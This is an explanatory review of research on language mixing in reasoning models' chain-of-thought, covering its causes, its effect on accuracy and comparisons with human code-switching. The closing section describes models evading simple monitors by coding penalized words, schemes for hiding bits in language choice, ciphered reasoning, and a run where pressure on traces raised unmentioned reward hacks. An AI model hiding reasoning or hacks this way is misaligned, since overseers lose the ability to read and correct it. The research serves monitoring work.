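On the English versions, no model in the table switched more often than QwQ-32B-Preview, which did so in only 0.6% of problems. Almost all the switching is from Chinese into English, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that English is the model's preferred language for reasoning. By the standard of these models, the unexpected Chinese that o1 users complained about looks unusual.

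Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining text contains a little mixed-language writing, so a pretrained model mixes languages a little. Training on people's answers and ratings suppresses the mixing, and RLVR removes the pressure against it.

The Qwen models fit this account better than the DeepSeek ones. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without a reward for language consistency, switched languages in only slightly more problems than DeepSeek-V3 and in fewer than R1, although DeepSeek had reported language mixing as a particular fault of R1-Zero. Li and colleagues suspect that their settings explain this result. They had every model choose its most probable token at each step, which excludes switches that appear only when a model picks a less probable one. They call their claim about RLVR preliminary because the models also differ in other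 parts of their training.

A model can also learn to switch languages by imitation. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning traces from R1, a process called distillation. The distilled model switched languages in 21.2% of Chinese problems, compared with 14.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. The average number of switches per problem hardly changed (1.94 against 1.98), so the distilled model made about as many switches in total, but across more problems.

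All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Such counts can go out of date quickly. The share of problems with a language switch fell by more than half from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview to its QwQ-32B, and Li and colleagues wonder whether the company had added a constraint on language.

### Four patterns in QwQ's reasoning

Li and colleagues sorted QwQ-32B-Preview's language switches into four patterns. In the most common one, the model inserts a short phrase from another language because it is more precise or takes fewer tokens, as with "undefined" in the Chinese sentence about dividing by zero.

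The model also uses English for technical terms, as in "我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法" ("I remember there's a method called polynomial long division"). Li and colleagues suggest that the model has limited room to store specialized vocabulary in several languages.

Some switches follow a habitual format. For example, the model writes "maybe我需要找到一个多项式 r(x)" ("Maybe I need to find a polynomial r(x)"), or states its conclusion in Chinese and then adds the English heading "Final Answer". It may have learned such phrases from its training examples.

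Finally, the model sometimes switches languages when it gets stuck. In one trace, it writes in Chinese that it may need to simplify further, then continues "或者,maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product" ("或者" means "or") and stays in English. Li and colleagues speculate that the model is trying to "clear its mind", but it often still fails to solve the problem after switching.

Other switches have a less obvious purpose. In one example, QwQ is given a problem in English about how many Trinkets 56 Drinkets are worth in an imaginary currency. It works through the problem in English, reaches 6, and then writes "一致的结果是6 Trinkets" ("The consistent result is 6 Trinkets") before returning to English. The content of this sentence only confirms the answer the model has just reached, and English would have expressed it equally well. A monitor looking for hidden messages might still find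 the switch suspicious.

### More languages and harder problems

Wang and colleagues, whose work Lin and Jurgens extended to more models and languages, studied mixing across 15 input languages in 2025. They detected the language of each line of a trace and measured the mixture by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the trace in language i. A trace all in English scores 0 bits, and an even split between two languages scores 1 bit. Nine lines of English and one of Chinese score about 0.47 bits. The measure ignores order, so a trace that alternates between two languages line by line gets the same score as one that changes once, halfway through. The detector assigns each line a single language, so it would probably miss one Chinese word in an English line.

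Wang and colleagues found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. They concluded that models fall back on English, and to a lesser extent Chinese, as working languages. Entropy rose with task difficulty across models and languages, and was significantly higher for STEM than for other subjects.

Harder problems produce longer traces, which give a model more chances to switch, but length doesn't fully explain the switching. Li and colleagues found that QwQ also switched slightly more often per token in longer traces, which contained a larger share of English.

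In newer open models, difficulty can trigger a much more sudden change. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) tested models on math problems at four levels of difficulty in eight languages, with instructions to reason and answer in the language of the question. The detected language was recorded for each trace as a whole. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasoned in Telugu 99.2% of the time on the easiest Telugu problems, but only 11.7% of the time one level up. In Russian the decline was smaller, from 97.1% on the easiest problems to 86.7% on the hardest. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any level.

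These percentages measure which language dominates a trace, so they can't show where in it the model switched. They do show that a model may ignore a direct instruction about language for ordinary reasons, such as a harder problem.

The language a model falls back on also depends on its training. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (September 2026), which compares ways of teaching a model to reason in ten languages, reports that training on English and all ten languages together kept the reasoning in the language of the question 95% to 100% of the time. Training a separate specialist for each region and then averaging the specialists' weights reduced this to between 17% and 59%. The averaging canceled out what each specialist had learned about matching the question's language, so the merged model reasoned in English instead.

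Lin and Jurgens found that English was the main language of mixed traces for most prompt languages, but that prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to traces mostly in Chinese. Neither language family nor script predicts this pattern. They also found that models often switch languages to translate part of the question into a language with more training data, or to quote the question in its original language.

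### How reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit

RLVR can make switching more common even though its reward depends only on the answer. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts a problem several times. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes those that score above it more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Chinese problem, and four of them include some English. Three of those four are correct, but only one of the four attempts in pure Chinese is. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.5. Training then encourages the three mixed attempts and one Chinese attempt that scored above the average, and discourages the other four, three of which are in pure Chinese, so mixing becomes more likely overall. This would happen even if the English words didn't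 help the model solve the problem, provided that they appeared more often in correct attempts.

Li and colleagues looked for this effect in saved copies of a small model, Tina-Open-RS1, from successive points in its GRPO training. They gave each copy English problems and compared mixed with single-language responses:

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
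|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher, as they must if the explanation is right. At step 1200 they scored lower, yet mixing later spread to all responses. The sample may be too small for the lower score to mean much. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixty-fourth, which suggests 64 responses per step and only nine in a single language at step 1200. The model is also unusual, because the larger distilled models that Li and colleagues tested never switched languages on English problems.

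Reinforcement learning can also reduce mixing. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO training that began with responses in several languages, including Chinese and Swahili, and quickly settled on English. In one run without language constraints, the output was 47% English and 42% Chinese during the first pass through the training data, and 83% English by the second. Some words from the question's language still appeared in the English reasoning.

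Both outcomes are consistent with GRPO strengthening whatever already works best for a particular model. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) adds that a reward for reasoning in a given language works only if the model already uses that language some of the time. GRPO can't reward attempts the model never makes. So RLVR doesn't inevitably produce mixed traces, and whether it does depends a good deal on how the model used languages before RLVR.

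To discourage language mixing while training R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. The reward made traces easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy.

The figures for R1 and R1-Zero suggest that such a reward can reduce the amount of foreign text without reducing the number of switches. In the Chinese problems where each model switched at all, R1-Zero switched about twice on average and R1 about sixteen times, yet a smaller share of R1's tokens were outside Chinese. R1 seems to have used English in many short stretches, and R1-Zero in a few longer ones. A reward based on the proportion of words would have this effect, since one English term in a long Chinese trace barely lowers the score. Anyone using language mixing to detect hidden messages therefore can't assume that less foreign text means fewer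 switch points.

### Does mixing make the answers better?

R1's loss of accuracy suggests that mixing languages helps, but the reward also gave the model a second goal to balance against correctness. Li and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on QwQ-32B-Preview, without retraining it. They gave it problems in Chinese and blocked every English token, so it could reason only in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a statistically significant drop.

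They got the opposite result on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the gaokao, China's college entrance exam, where the model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to mix languages. Li and colleagues think the model had probably been trained on more problems of this kind in Chinese, and that its usual tendency to switch to English was a mistake here.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. Blocking a token forces the model to write a less likely one, which alone could lower accuracy. If the model was about to write "undefined", it must continue some other way, and there may not be a good alternative.

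The benefit may come from mixing two languages, or simply from being able to use the better one. When QwQ-32B-Preview received the MATH500 problems in English, it almost never mixed languages and scored 92.6%, two points higher than with mixed reasoning on the Chinese versions. On the gaokao problems, it scored higher on the Chinese versions than on the English ones, 87.7% to 84.3%. In each case the model did well in the language that suited the problems, which fits the second explanation.

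Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that mixing languages has no special advantage. When they blocked tokens from other writing systems, a model reasoned as accurately in one well-chosen script as in two. Blocking by script is a coarse control, because English, French and Swahili all use Latin letters. Still, if mixing had a special advantage, allowing a second script should have improved accuracy.

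Several studies from 2026 also find that models perform better with a particular language. In *GRPO Beyond English*, models were trained in several languages, and those rewarded for reasoning in English scored 6.6 points higher than those rewarded for reasoning in the language of the question. *Beyond Accuracy* kept each math problem in its original language but switched the worked examples that preceded it to English or Chinese. This raised accuracy, but the model then tended to answer in the language of the examples.

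In the most striking case, from Shafique and Marchisio, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 4.5% on the easiest Swahili problems to 35.7% on harder ones, while the share of its traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9%. The two levels contain different problems, so the change of language may not account for the whole gain, but harder problems should have lowered the score. Poor reasoning in Swahili can explain why the model switches languages, without any hidden message. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that controlling the language of a model's reasoning lowers its accuracy.

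The best evidence that mixing itself helps comes from models trained to do it. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained models on reasoning that switches between Korean and English. English anchored the reasoning, while Korean avoided errors that translation can introduce. These models did better than models trained on reasoning in one language. But people designed this format for a purpose, so it may not reflect what models do when nobody asks them to mix.

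The correlational evidence is less clear. Lin and Jurgens analyzed 80,532 responses from models they had trained in various ways and from the original versions. Responses mainly in English had almost twice the odds of being correct as those mainly in the prompt's language (coefficient 0.65). Among mixed responses, a more even balance of languages was associated with correct answers, as were switches that used words with the right meaning. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers (−0.15), although an earlier set of 7,000 traces had shown no significant effect of frequency. *x1* (2026) reports slightly larger net gains where mixing increased than where it decreased, but the difference on one of its two benchmarks was only 0.05 percentage points. Models may also switch more because they are struggling, so we can't tell from these correlations how switching affects accuracy.

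Li and colleagues also tested switches one at a time. They either blocked a switch that the model was about to make or forced one at a point where both languages were fairly likely, then let the model finish. They called a switch helpful if the answer was correct only with it, harmful if the answer was correct only without it, and neutral otherwise. Of the 2,144 switches in the test portion of the MATH500 data, 1,699 were neutral, 241 helpful and 204 harmful.

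About four in five switches made no difference to whether the answer was correct. The other 445 helped or harmed, but the choice of language may not be the reason. Any change of wording can change the rest of a long trace, so replacing an English word with another English word might change some answers too. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 445 switches affected correctness because of their language.

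Li and colleagues then trained a small network (a probe) to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help. Using the probe to block or force switches as the model wrote raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the gaokao problems. About two-thirds of the interventions on the gaokao problems favored English, even though Chinese was the stronger language there. This is some evidence that mixing languages helps in ways beyond choosing the better one. However, each gaokao test used about 24 problems, so the gain there is less than one extra correct answer per test.

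### What happens inside the model?

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for a cause of language mixing. A language model turns its final layer's activity into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The mix of scripts in these internal predictions closely matched the mix in the written trace, so Wang and colleagues concluded that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences.

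*Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) found something similar in a model trained on mixed Korean and English reasoning. On harder problems, the model wrote less Korean, and its late layers gave Korean tokens a lower probability. The middle layers showed no clear difference. According to the paper, these results don't identify the language a model reasons in or a common mechanism behind the two changes. Late layers feed almost directly into the output, so we should expect some agreement with the written text.

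Other research looks at the moment of the switch, mostly in ordinary responses rather than reasoning traces. *SASFT* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to particular languages. When a model unexpectedly switches to a language, that language's features are too active. Training the model to keep those features at normal levels reduces such switches. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traces unintended switches to failures in the model's final layers and reduces the switches by editing a small number of neurons.

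According to apnea's summary in *Spontaneous Language Switching in LLMs* (2026), Xiao and colleagues propose that two processes compete, one that tracks the language in use and one that retrieves meaning independently of language. In their account, an unintended switch occurs when meaning retrieval overpowers language tracking. The summary reports that about 0.019% of neurons are involved and that retraining only those cut switching by 20.8%. These figures deserve some caution, because the summary also attributes Li and colleagues' 5.6-point result to DeepSeek-R1 rather than QwQ-32B-Preview.

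Random noise can also cause mixing. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) added noise to models' internal activity and found that, at certain noise levels, models given English prompts began alternating between English and other languages, such as Chinese. Some of these mixed traces reached correct answers where English-only reasoning had failed. The paper suggests that mixing may give access to knowledge stored differently in different languages. A simpler possibility is that the noise gave the model another attempt by a different route, and the change of language was a side effect.

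## Do reasoning models switch languages the way people do?

Reasoning models' language switching only partly resembles people's. Models quote words in their original language, as people do, and they often turn to a stronger language when a question is in a weaker one. But they also reason in languages that nobody in the conversation has used. The largest models in one study can usually tell a natural German-English switch from an altered one, but they do worse with Chinese and English, the pair in most of the examples that raised suspicion.

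Li and colleagues find it plausible that models switch languages the way people do, because both might switch to be precise or to save effort. But people and models could share those reasons and still switch at different points.

### What kinds of switches do traces contain?

Lin and Jurgens gathered 14,000 traces from 17 models in 23 languages and 12 scripts, on tasks ranging from math and coding to law and social judgment. They had a language model read traces and propose ways to distinguish switching strategies, such as by the length of the switched text. Software then grouped similar proposals into topics, which Lin and Jurgens used to build a taxonomy of function, form and coherence.

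Function is what a switch does, such as translating part of the question, clearing up an ambiguous term, or keeping a word in its original language. Form covers the direction and length of a switch, and what each language is used for. For example, a trace could use English for its main reasoning and for remarks like "Wait" or "Hmm", and Korean for quotations. Coherence covers whether the mixed text reads smoothly, uses the switched words with the right meaning, and keeps its terminology consistent.

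The labels are only partly reliable. A human evaluator checked whether the proposed criteria were plausible, but that check wouldn't reveal any the model had missed. The software that identifies the language of each word was right 93.3% of the time on 140 traces. At that rate it would mislabel about 67 words in a 1,000-word trace, and each isolated mistake could create two false switch points. Another model scored how fluent the switching was. Its rankings agreed only moderately with existing fluency scores for 5,000 texts (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement), and less so for Chinese-English text (0.37).

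### Quoting the question

Some switches come from the question itself. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) studied how the s1 models reason about grade-school math problems in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese. Other researchers had made these models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 English reasoning traces. At least 92.5% of the sentences in the reasoning were entirely in English. Most of the others followed a pattern the paper calls quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and then discusses it in English.

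In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fiber and half as much white. The model quotes the phrase about the white fiber and writes a question in English about whether その ("that") refers to the blue. It then makes up a different Japanese phrase and writes that this wording would have changed the problem. Yong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is reasoning about the Japanese sentence itself, not just translating it. Even when a sentence mixed languages without quotation marks, the non-English words came from the question at least 70% of the time.

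People also quote in the original language, but the models may do it for a simpler reason. The English traces in s1's training data often quote the English question before discussing it. s1 learned to do the same, so it switches languages whenever it quotes a question that isn't in English. A monitor can check this kind of switch by looking for the same words in the question. Quotation doesn't explain why QwQ uses English terms in its Chinese reasoning about Chinese problems, though.

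### Falling back on a stronger language

*Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) found that two distilled DeepSeek models often switched to English partway through their reasoning, even when the prompt was entirely in another language. *Let's Think 一步一步* (Lin and Jurgens, 2025), a workshop study of 7,000 traces from 15 models, lists compensatory switching as one way models resemble people. This resembles the switching among the East Harlem residents who changed languages because they didn't know enough Spanish or enough English.

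English can make up for a model's weakness in another language. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing nouns in Arabic test questions with English ones raised the accuracy of one small model, Mistral 7B, from 35% to 48%.

A bilingual person who gets stuck will usually fall back on a language the listener knows. In one example from *Let's Think 一步一步*, a model receives an Arabic prompt about a young woman with a job offer in another city. It reasons in Chinese, quotes an Arabic phrase mid-sentence, and then answers in English. The English answer is easy to explain because the prompt asked for the form "Selected action is" followed by a letter, but the Chinese reasoning is harder to explain.

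Models in the larger 2026 corpus also often reasoned in Chinese when prompted in Arabic, Hindi or Thai. Nine of the 17 models officially support only English and Chinese among the languages tested. This may explain why they switch out of Arabic, but not why they choose Chinese over English.

Models also don't show the link that Poplack found between fluency and more intricate switching. QwQ writes both Chinese and English well, yet it switches for quoted phrases, technical terms and openers such as "maybe", as a less fluent bilingual might. Simple switches in a trace are therefore a poor guide to how well the model handles either language.

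### Right words and smooth sentences

The 2025 workshop study reported that more fluent switching helped models in languages with little training data. If so, training for correct answers might also teach models to switch fluently. Lin and Jurgens's later study of 80,532 responses, more than ten times as many, suggests otherwise. A one-standard-deviation increase in the accuracy of switched words was associated with about 22% higher odds of a correct answer, while the same increase in fluency was associated with about 8% lower odds (coefficients of 0.20 and −0.08).

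Accuracy here means that a switched word has the right meaning for its context. If a model writes the Chinese word for "area" where it needs "perimeter", it has made a mathematical mistake, even if the word fits smoothly into the sentence. A correct term in an awkward position doesn't necessarily harm the reasoning.

These are correlations, and a model that understands the question will tend both to choose the right words and to answer correctly. The small negative figure for fluency doesn't show that smooth switching is harmful, since the fluency scores are rough and probably overlap with the accuracy scores. But correct answers don't seem to depend on fluent switching, so RLVR probably does little to make a model follow the grammatical rules of switching, and innocent traces may break those rules fairly often.

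The study's abstract also links dense switching to wrong answers, based on the same 80,532 responses. Three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them gave these responses to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The earlier 7,000 traces showed no significant effect, but this doesn't contradict the link, because a smaller sample could easily miss an effect of this size (about 14% lower odds of a correct answer per standard deviation). None of the seven languages is Chinese, so the larger sample is a poor guide to Chinese-English switching.

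Lin and Jurgens also tried to change how the three models switch. Training on ordinary translation into English made the models' switched words more accurate, while training on reasoning traces changed almost nothing, even when the traces mixed languages. Lin and Jurgens used only a million tokens per language, but the result fits their view that translation is a central function of switching in traces.

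### Can models tell where a switch belongs?

A fluency score applies to a whole trace, so it can't show whether each switch is where a bilingual person would put it. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) studied individual switch points by pairing real mixed-language sentences, mostly from Twitter, with altered versions. They moved a switch point in each sentence by translating a word next to it. For example, one German-English tweet includes "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen" ("And I said maybe sing a bit more quietly"), and the altered version has "And I said maybe a little leiser singen". Both versions switch languages once, so a preference for the original can't come from the number of switches.

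Sterner and Teufel told bilingual people that one sentence in each pair was genuine and asked them to pick it. For each language model, they checked which sentence it considered more probable. In a companion study, *Code-Switching and Syntax* (2025), they also trained a tiny network that sees only grammatical information. These are the shares of pairs in which each preferred the genuine sentence, where guessing would give 50%:

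| | German–English | Spanish–English | Turkish–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual people | 79.4% | 85.1% | 87.6% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 62.9% | 64.1% | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 74.8% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 67.7% |
| Grammar-only network | 79.4% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 66.7% |

The largest Llama model scored within five points of people on German and English. In 22 of the German-English sentence pairs, all three bilingual judges preferred the altered sentence to the real tweet, and the model mostly did too. This suggests that it had learned something about what people find natural, and wasn't just recognizing real tweets. In most language pairs, the probabilities it gave the two sentences differed more when the altered word was a grammatical word such as a pronoun or an auxiliary verb. Linguists have long argued that such words are harder to switch.

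For Chinese and English, larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also did poorly. Sterner and Teufel suggest that the lack of a shared script may contribute. The Chinese-English sentences came from recorded speech instead of tweets, but so did the Turkish-German ones, on which larger models did do better.

Sterner and Teufel excluded switch points next to a noun from the benchmark because it was often hard to keep the two sentences equally complex there. This omission matters because many switches in traces involve nouns, including QwQ's technical terms. The models tested were also ordinary language models from 2024 or earlier, so current reasoning models may do better.

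The grammar-only network was given each word's part of speech, grammatical links to other words and language, but never the word itself. After training on about 7,500 pairs of German-English sentences, it judged such pairs as accurately as bilingual people did. The grammar around a switch therefore reveals a lot about whether the switch is natural, even though later data have contradicted every theory of switching so far. With the same training, the network scored 72% to 76% on other language pairs from Twitter but did worse on recorded speech. Its confidence was also unrelated to how many people agreed about a sentence pair, so it may not judge sentences the way people do.

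Models may understand text with unnatural language switches about as well as text with natural ones, even if they can tell the two apart. Mohamed and colleagues inserted foreign nouns into English questions only where the equivalence constraint and the Matrix Language Frame model allow them. The accuracy of a large Llama model fell from 70% to 66% or 67%, depending on the foreign language. When they instead replaced about a fifth of the tokens at random, it fell only to 67% or 68%. They had expected random switches to do more harm. The two methods may have replaced different amounts of text, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, ungrammatical switches don't seem to reduce accuracy much more than grammatical ones, so a model might have little trouble rereading ungrammatical switches in its own trace.

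### How natural is the mixed text that models write?

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, had GPT-5.2 rewrite English factual questions as mixed text. Native speakers then rated from 1 to 5 how natural the results sounded. The ratings depended heavily on the instructions:

| Instruction to GPT-5.2 | All language pairs | Chinese–English | French–English |
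|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at random | 3.53 | 3.46 | 2.34 |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 3.53 | 2.48 |
| Switch naturally, keeping English grammar | 2.99 | 3.08 | 1.09 |
| Switch naturally, keeping the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.49 | 3.22 |

Asking the model to switch languages naturally worked only slightly better than asking it to switch at random. Specifying the grammar made a much bigger difference. The model could write mixed Chinese and English text that people found very natural, but only when told which language should supply the grammatical frame.

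The raters' preference resembles the habits of Welsh-English speakers, who nearly always use Welsh grammar when they mix the two languages. QwQ's Chinese sentences with English terms follow the pattern that raters liked best, while English sentences with foreign words, such as "the ratio of 相似 triangles", follow the one they liked least. A mixed-language trace can therefore sound unnatural to a bilingual reader just because the model is reasoning in English.

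GPT-5.2 wrote the mixed text on request, which may differ from what models do in their own reasoning. When Winata and colleagues gave the mixed questions to other models, the reasoning traces were consistently in English, even when most of the question wasn't. A bilingual person might well have replied in the same mixture. Neither these ratings nor the sentence-pair tests cover switch points in reasoning traces, so they are only indirect evidence of whether traces follow the grammatical rules.

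### Which human theories carry over?

Theories of human language switching mostly describe people talking to each other. A model writing a reasoning trace differs from those people in four ways, each of which affects different theories. It has no conversational partner, it didn't grow up in a community and learn its habits, it doesn't have to plan speech in real time, and it learned mostly from text in one language at a time.

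Myers-Scotton's markedness model explains little when there is no listener to notice an unexpected choice of language. The idea that a switch alerts the listener to unexpected information also depends on having a listener. Models may still reproduce these patterns because they learned from text that people wrote for each other. But linguists have mostly studied conversation, and a trace is closer to private notes, so the scratch work of bilingual people would be a fairer comparison.

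A model's training is its closest equivalent to a community. The Qwen2.5 models that became s1 originally answered in the language of the question, but training on only 1,000 English examples made them reason mainly in English. Human communities are unlikely to change their habits so abruptly. A baseline for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

Effort-based explanations of language switching depend on how people produce speech. People find some words harder to retrieve than others, whereas a standard transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however rare the word. Using fewer tokens reduces the total computation, so word length could still matter. Researchers can also measure whether switches in traces fall on unpredictable words, but a match with people wouldn't show that the cause is the same.

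The trigger theory applies in part to reasoning models. Broersma and de Bot's version depends on planning whole clauses. In a simpler version that needs no planning, a Chinese word already in a model's context can make another Chinese word more probable.

The grammatical theories depend least on conversation, so they are the best candidates for a baseline. MacSwan's is the clearest case, because it requires a mixed sentence only to satisfy its two grammars, which a model could in principle learn from text in each language separately. A model could learn in the same way to favor equivalence points, where the next word fits the word order of both languages. The Matrix Language Frame model is harder to transfer, because its principles are strict only for classic code-switching, and nobody has established whether switching by reasoning models is of that kind.

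The Chinese-English results count against the idea that text in each language separately is enough. If it were, the larger Llama models should have picked out the genuine sentence better than the smaller ones, as they did for German and English.

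## Can models hide messages in their reasoning?

Small models have learned during training to hide parts of their reasoning from a very simple monitor. But nobody has yet shown a model doing difficult reasoning inside text that a careful reader would take for something else. No study has found a model using its choice of language as a covert signal without deliberate training or prompting.

### Computing a step and hiding it

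To encode its reasoning, a model must be able to work out a step without stating it openly and put the result into text that reads normally.

Suppose a model has to track a coin that someone keeps turning over, while its trace appears to be about triangles. Each time someone turns the coin, the model could write the next technical term in English for heads and in Chinese for tails. It would have to update the coin's state inside its layers, since it can't write "now it's tails". It would also need a technical term at the right moment that looked natural in either language. If none came up, it would have to force one in, and a reader might notice.

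The side of a coin takes only one bit to encode, but arithmetic takes many more. Multiplying 234 by 789 on paper starts with 234 × 9 = 2,106, which takes twelve bits. If a Chinese trace encoded a twelve-bit number in the language of twelve technical terms, about six of them would typically be in English. Li and colleagues would count that as about twelve switches, whereas QwQ-32B-Preview averaged about seven in a whole Chinese problem. The multiplication then needs two more products and a sum. Language choice could therefore convey a yes or a no without attracting much attention, but it is poorly suited to storing the intermediate results of long multiplication.

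A model needs a code to hide a calculation only if the calculation is too long to do entirely in its layers. If a model can do three steps in its layers and the task takes twelve, it could hide its result in the reasoning trace after steps three, six and nine, and read each one back before continuing.

Many experiments test an easier version of the problem, in which the text is openly in code. The cipher rot13, for example, replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so "similar" becomes "fvzvyne". These experiments test whether a model can reason in code, but not whether it can disguise the code as ordinary text.

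In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt trained models to encode their reasoning using a codebook that the researchers supplied. This showed that a model can use a code, but not that it would come up with one.

### What happens when training penalizes certain words?

Skaf and colleagues supplied no codebook. They trained small models on tasks where a written trace helps, rewarded correct answers, and deducted points whenever the trace contained certain strings:

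reward = task score − penalty for forbidden strings

They forbade strings that the model would normally need. Their monitor was a program that looked for exact matches and understood nothing else.

On multiplication problems, the model got around each ban with a substitute. When the researchers penalized the asterisk, it wrote "times". When they banned "times", "by" and several other strings, it used the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. They then banned about 70 ways of expressing multiplication, and it switched to a Unicode character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk.

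The coin-flip task produced something more like a code. The model was told which side the coin started on and whether each flip changed it, and had to give the final side. When the words "Heads" and "Tails" were forbidden, it wrote "R" and "L" instead. Other runs produced "S" and "D", or "P" and "D", which have no obvious connection with coins. Only one of the three runs in the main experiment settled on a working solution in the time allowed.

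Skaf and colleagues then checked whether the letters mattered by writing the start of the trace themselves and letting the model continue. The model got 98% of 320 problems right, both when it wrote the whole trace and when they supplied only the words "Flip 1". Accuracy fell to 56% when they always put "R" after those words, and to 55% when they always put "L". We would expect about this accuracy if the model relied entirely on the letter, because a fixed letter is wrong about half the time, and a model that starts from the wrong side and tracks every later flip correctly will end on the wrong side.

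In the remaining task, the model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and lost points for using certain characters' names. It began using stand-ins such as nicknames. It almost immediately did the same for names it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general way of avoiding names rather than just a list of replacements. The evidence that these stand-ins mattered is less direct. The model's scores fell when the names first disappeared, then recovered as the stand-ins spread.

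These results count as steganography only because the monitor was so weak. Any person or language model reading "Flip 1: R" beside a coin problem would quickly guess the code. Skaf and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may use much more sophisticated monitors. The experiments better support the narrower claim that penalizing useful words can change a model's wording without changing its method.

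That claim matters for language mixing because developers sometimes penalize mixing, as DeepSeek did mildly with its language consistency reward for R1. If a Chinese word was helping the model, the reward would favor any replacement that passed as English, even if the model used it to mean something an English reader would not expect. Skaf and colleagues worry about similarly harmless-looking rules. For instance, a model that learns not to swear in its traces might acquire a general habit of disguising things and later use it to hide something dangerous. So far they have only shown the habit spreading from some names to others, which is a much narrower effect.

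A penalty can also make a model just leave things out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run that put pressure on the trace. Signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut without doing the task properly, rose by 26%. Words associated with hacking fell by 61%, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Unmentioned hacks make monitoring harder, but they put no message in the trace, so studying where the model switches languages wouldn't reveal them.

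### Can models reason in an open code?

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested 28 ciphers. For each cipher, they prompted up to ten models to reason in it, and also fine-tuned them on examples. They measured how well the models solved math problems this way. They also had the models translate ciphered text into English, to see whether they understood it.

Models often reasoned much worse in a cipher even when they could translate it accurately. Even the strongest models struggled to reason in lesser-known ciphers, though they reasoned accurately in rot13. Models reasoned better in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data. More fine-tuning improved their reasoning in ciphers, but slowly.

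Guo and colleagues count translated text as a kind of ciphered reasoning. By that definition, Chinese is one of the easiest ciphers for a model like QwQ, which has read a huge amount of it, but also one of the least secret. A model has probably had little practice with any code obscure enough to defeat a good monitor. So I doubt that a model would stumble on a complete private language, although reinforcement learning could in principle supply the practice.

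The coin-flip result is consistent with this, because that model replaced two words with two letters and wrote everything else in English, which is far easier than reasoning with every word in cipher. A code based on where the model switches languages would be closer to the coin-flip case, since the words would keep their usual meanings and the model would have to learn only what the choice of language stood for.

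### Hiding the reasoning in innocent text

*NEST* (2026) tested the harder case, where the reasoning has to help the model while the text around it looks ordinary. Its key comparison was with meaningless filler tokens.

Writing any text lets a model do more computation, because each new token brings another pass through its layers. A model might therefore solve a problem better after writing a paragraph about birds than after writing nothing, even if the paragraph contained no hidden reasoning. If a row of dots helps just as much, the improvement didn't depend on the words about birds.

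Disguised reasoning helped no more than filler, so it wasn't encoded reasoning in Skaf and colleagues' sense. We can't tell from this whether the model failed to work out the hidden step or worked it out but couldn't fit it into the text, because either failure would produce the same result.

### Working without writing it down

Newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI used this ability as one indicator of how hard models are to monitor. The ability improved as base models, the models that come out of pretraining, got better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture also improved it.

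The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, which follows from surprisal:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

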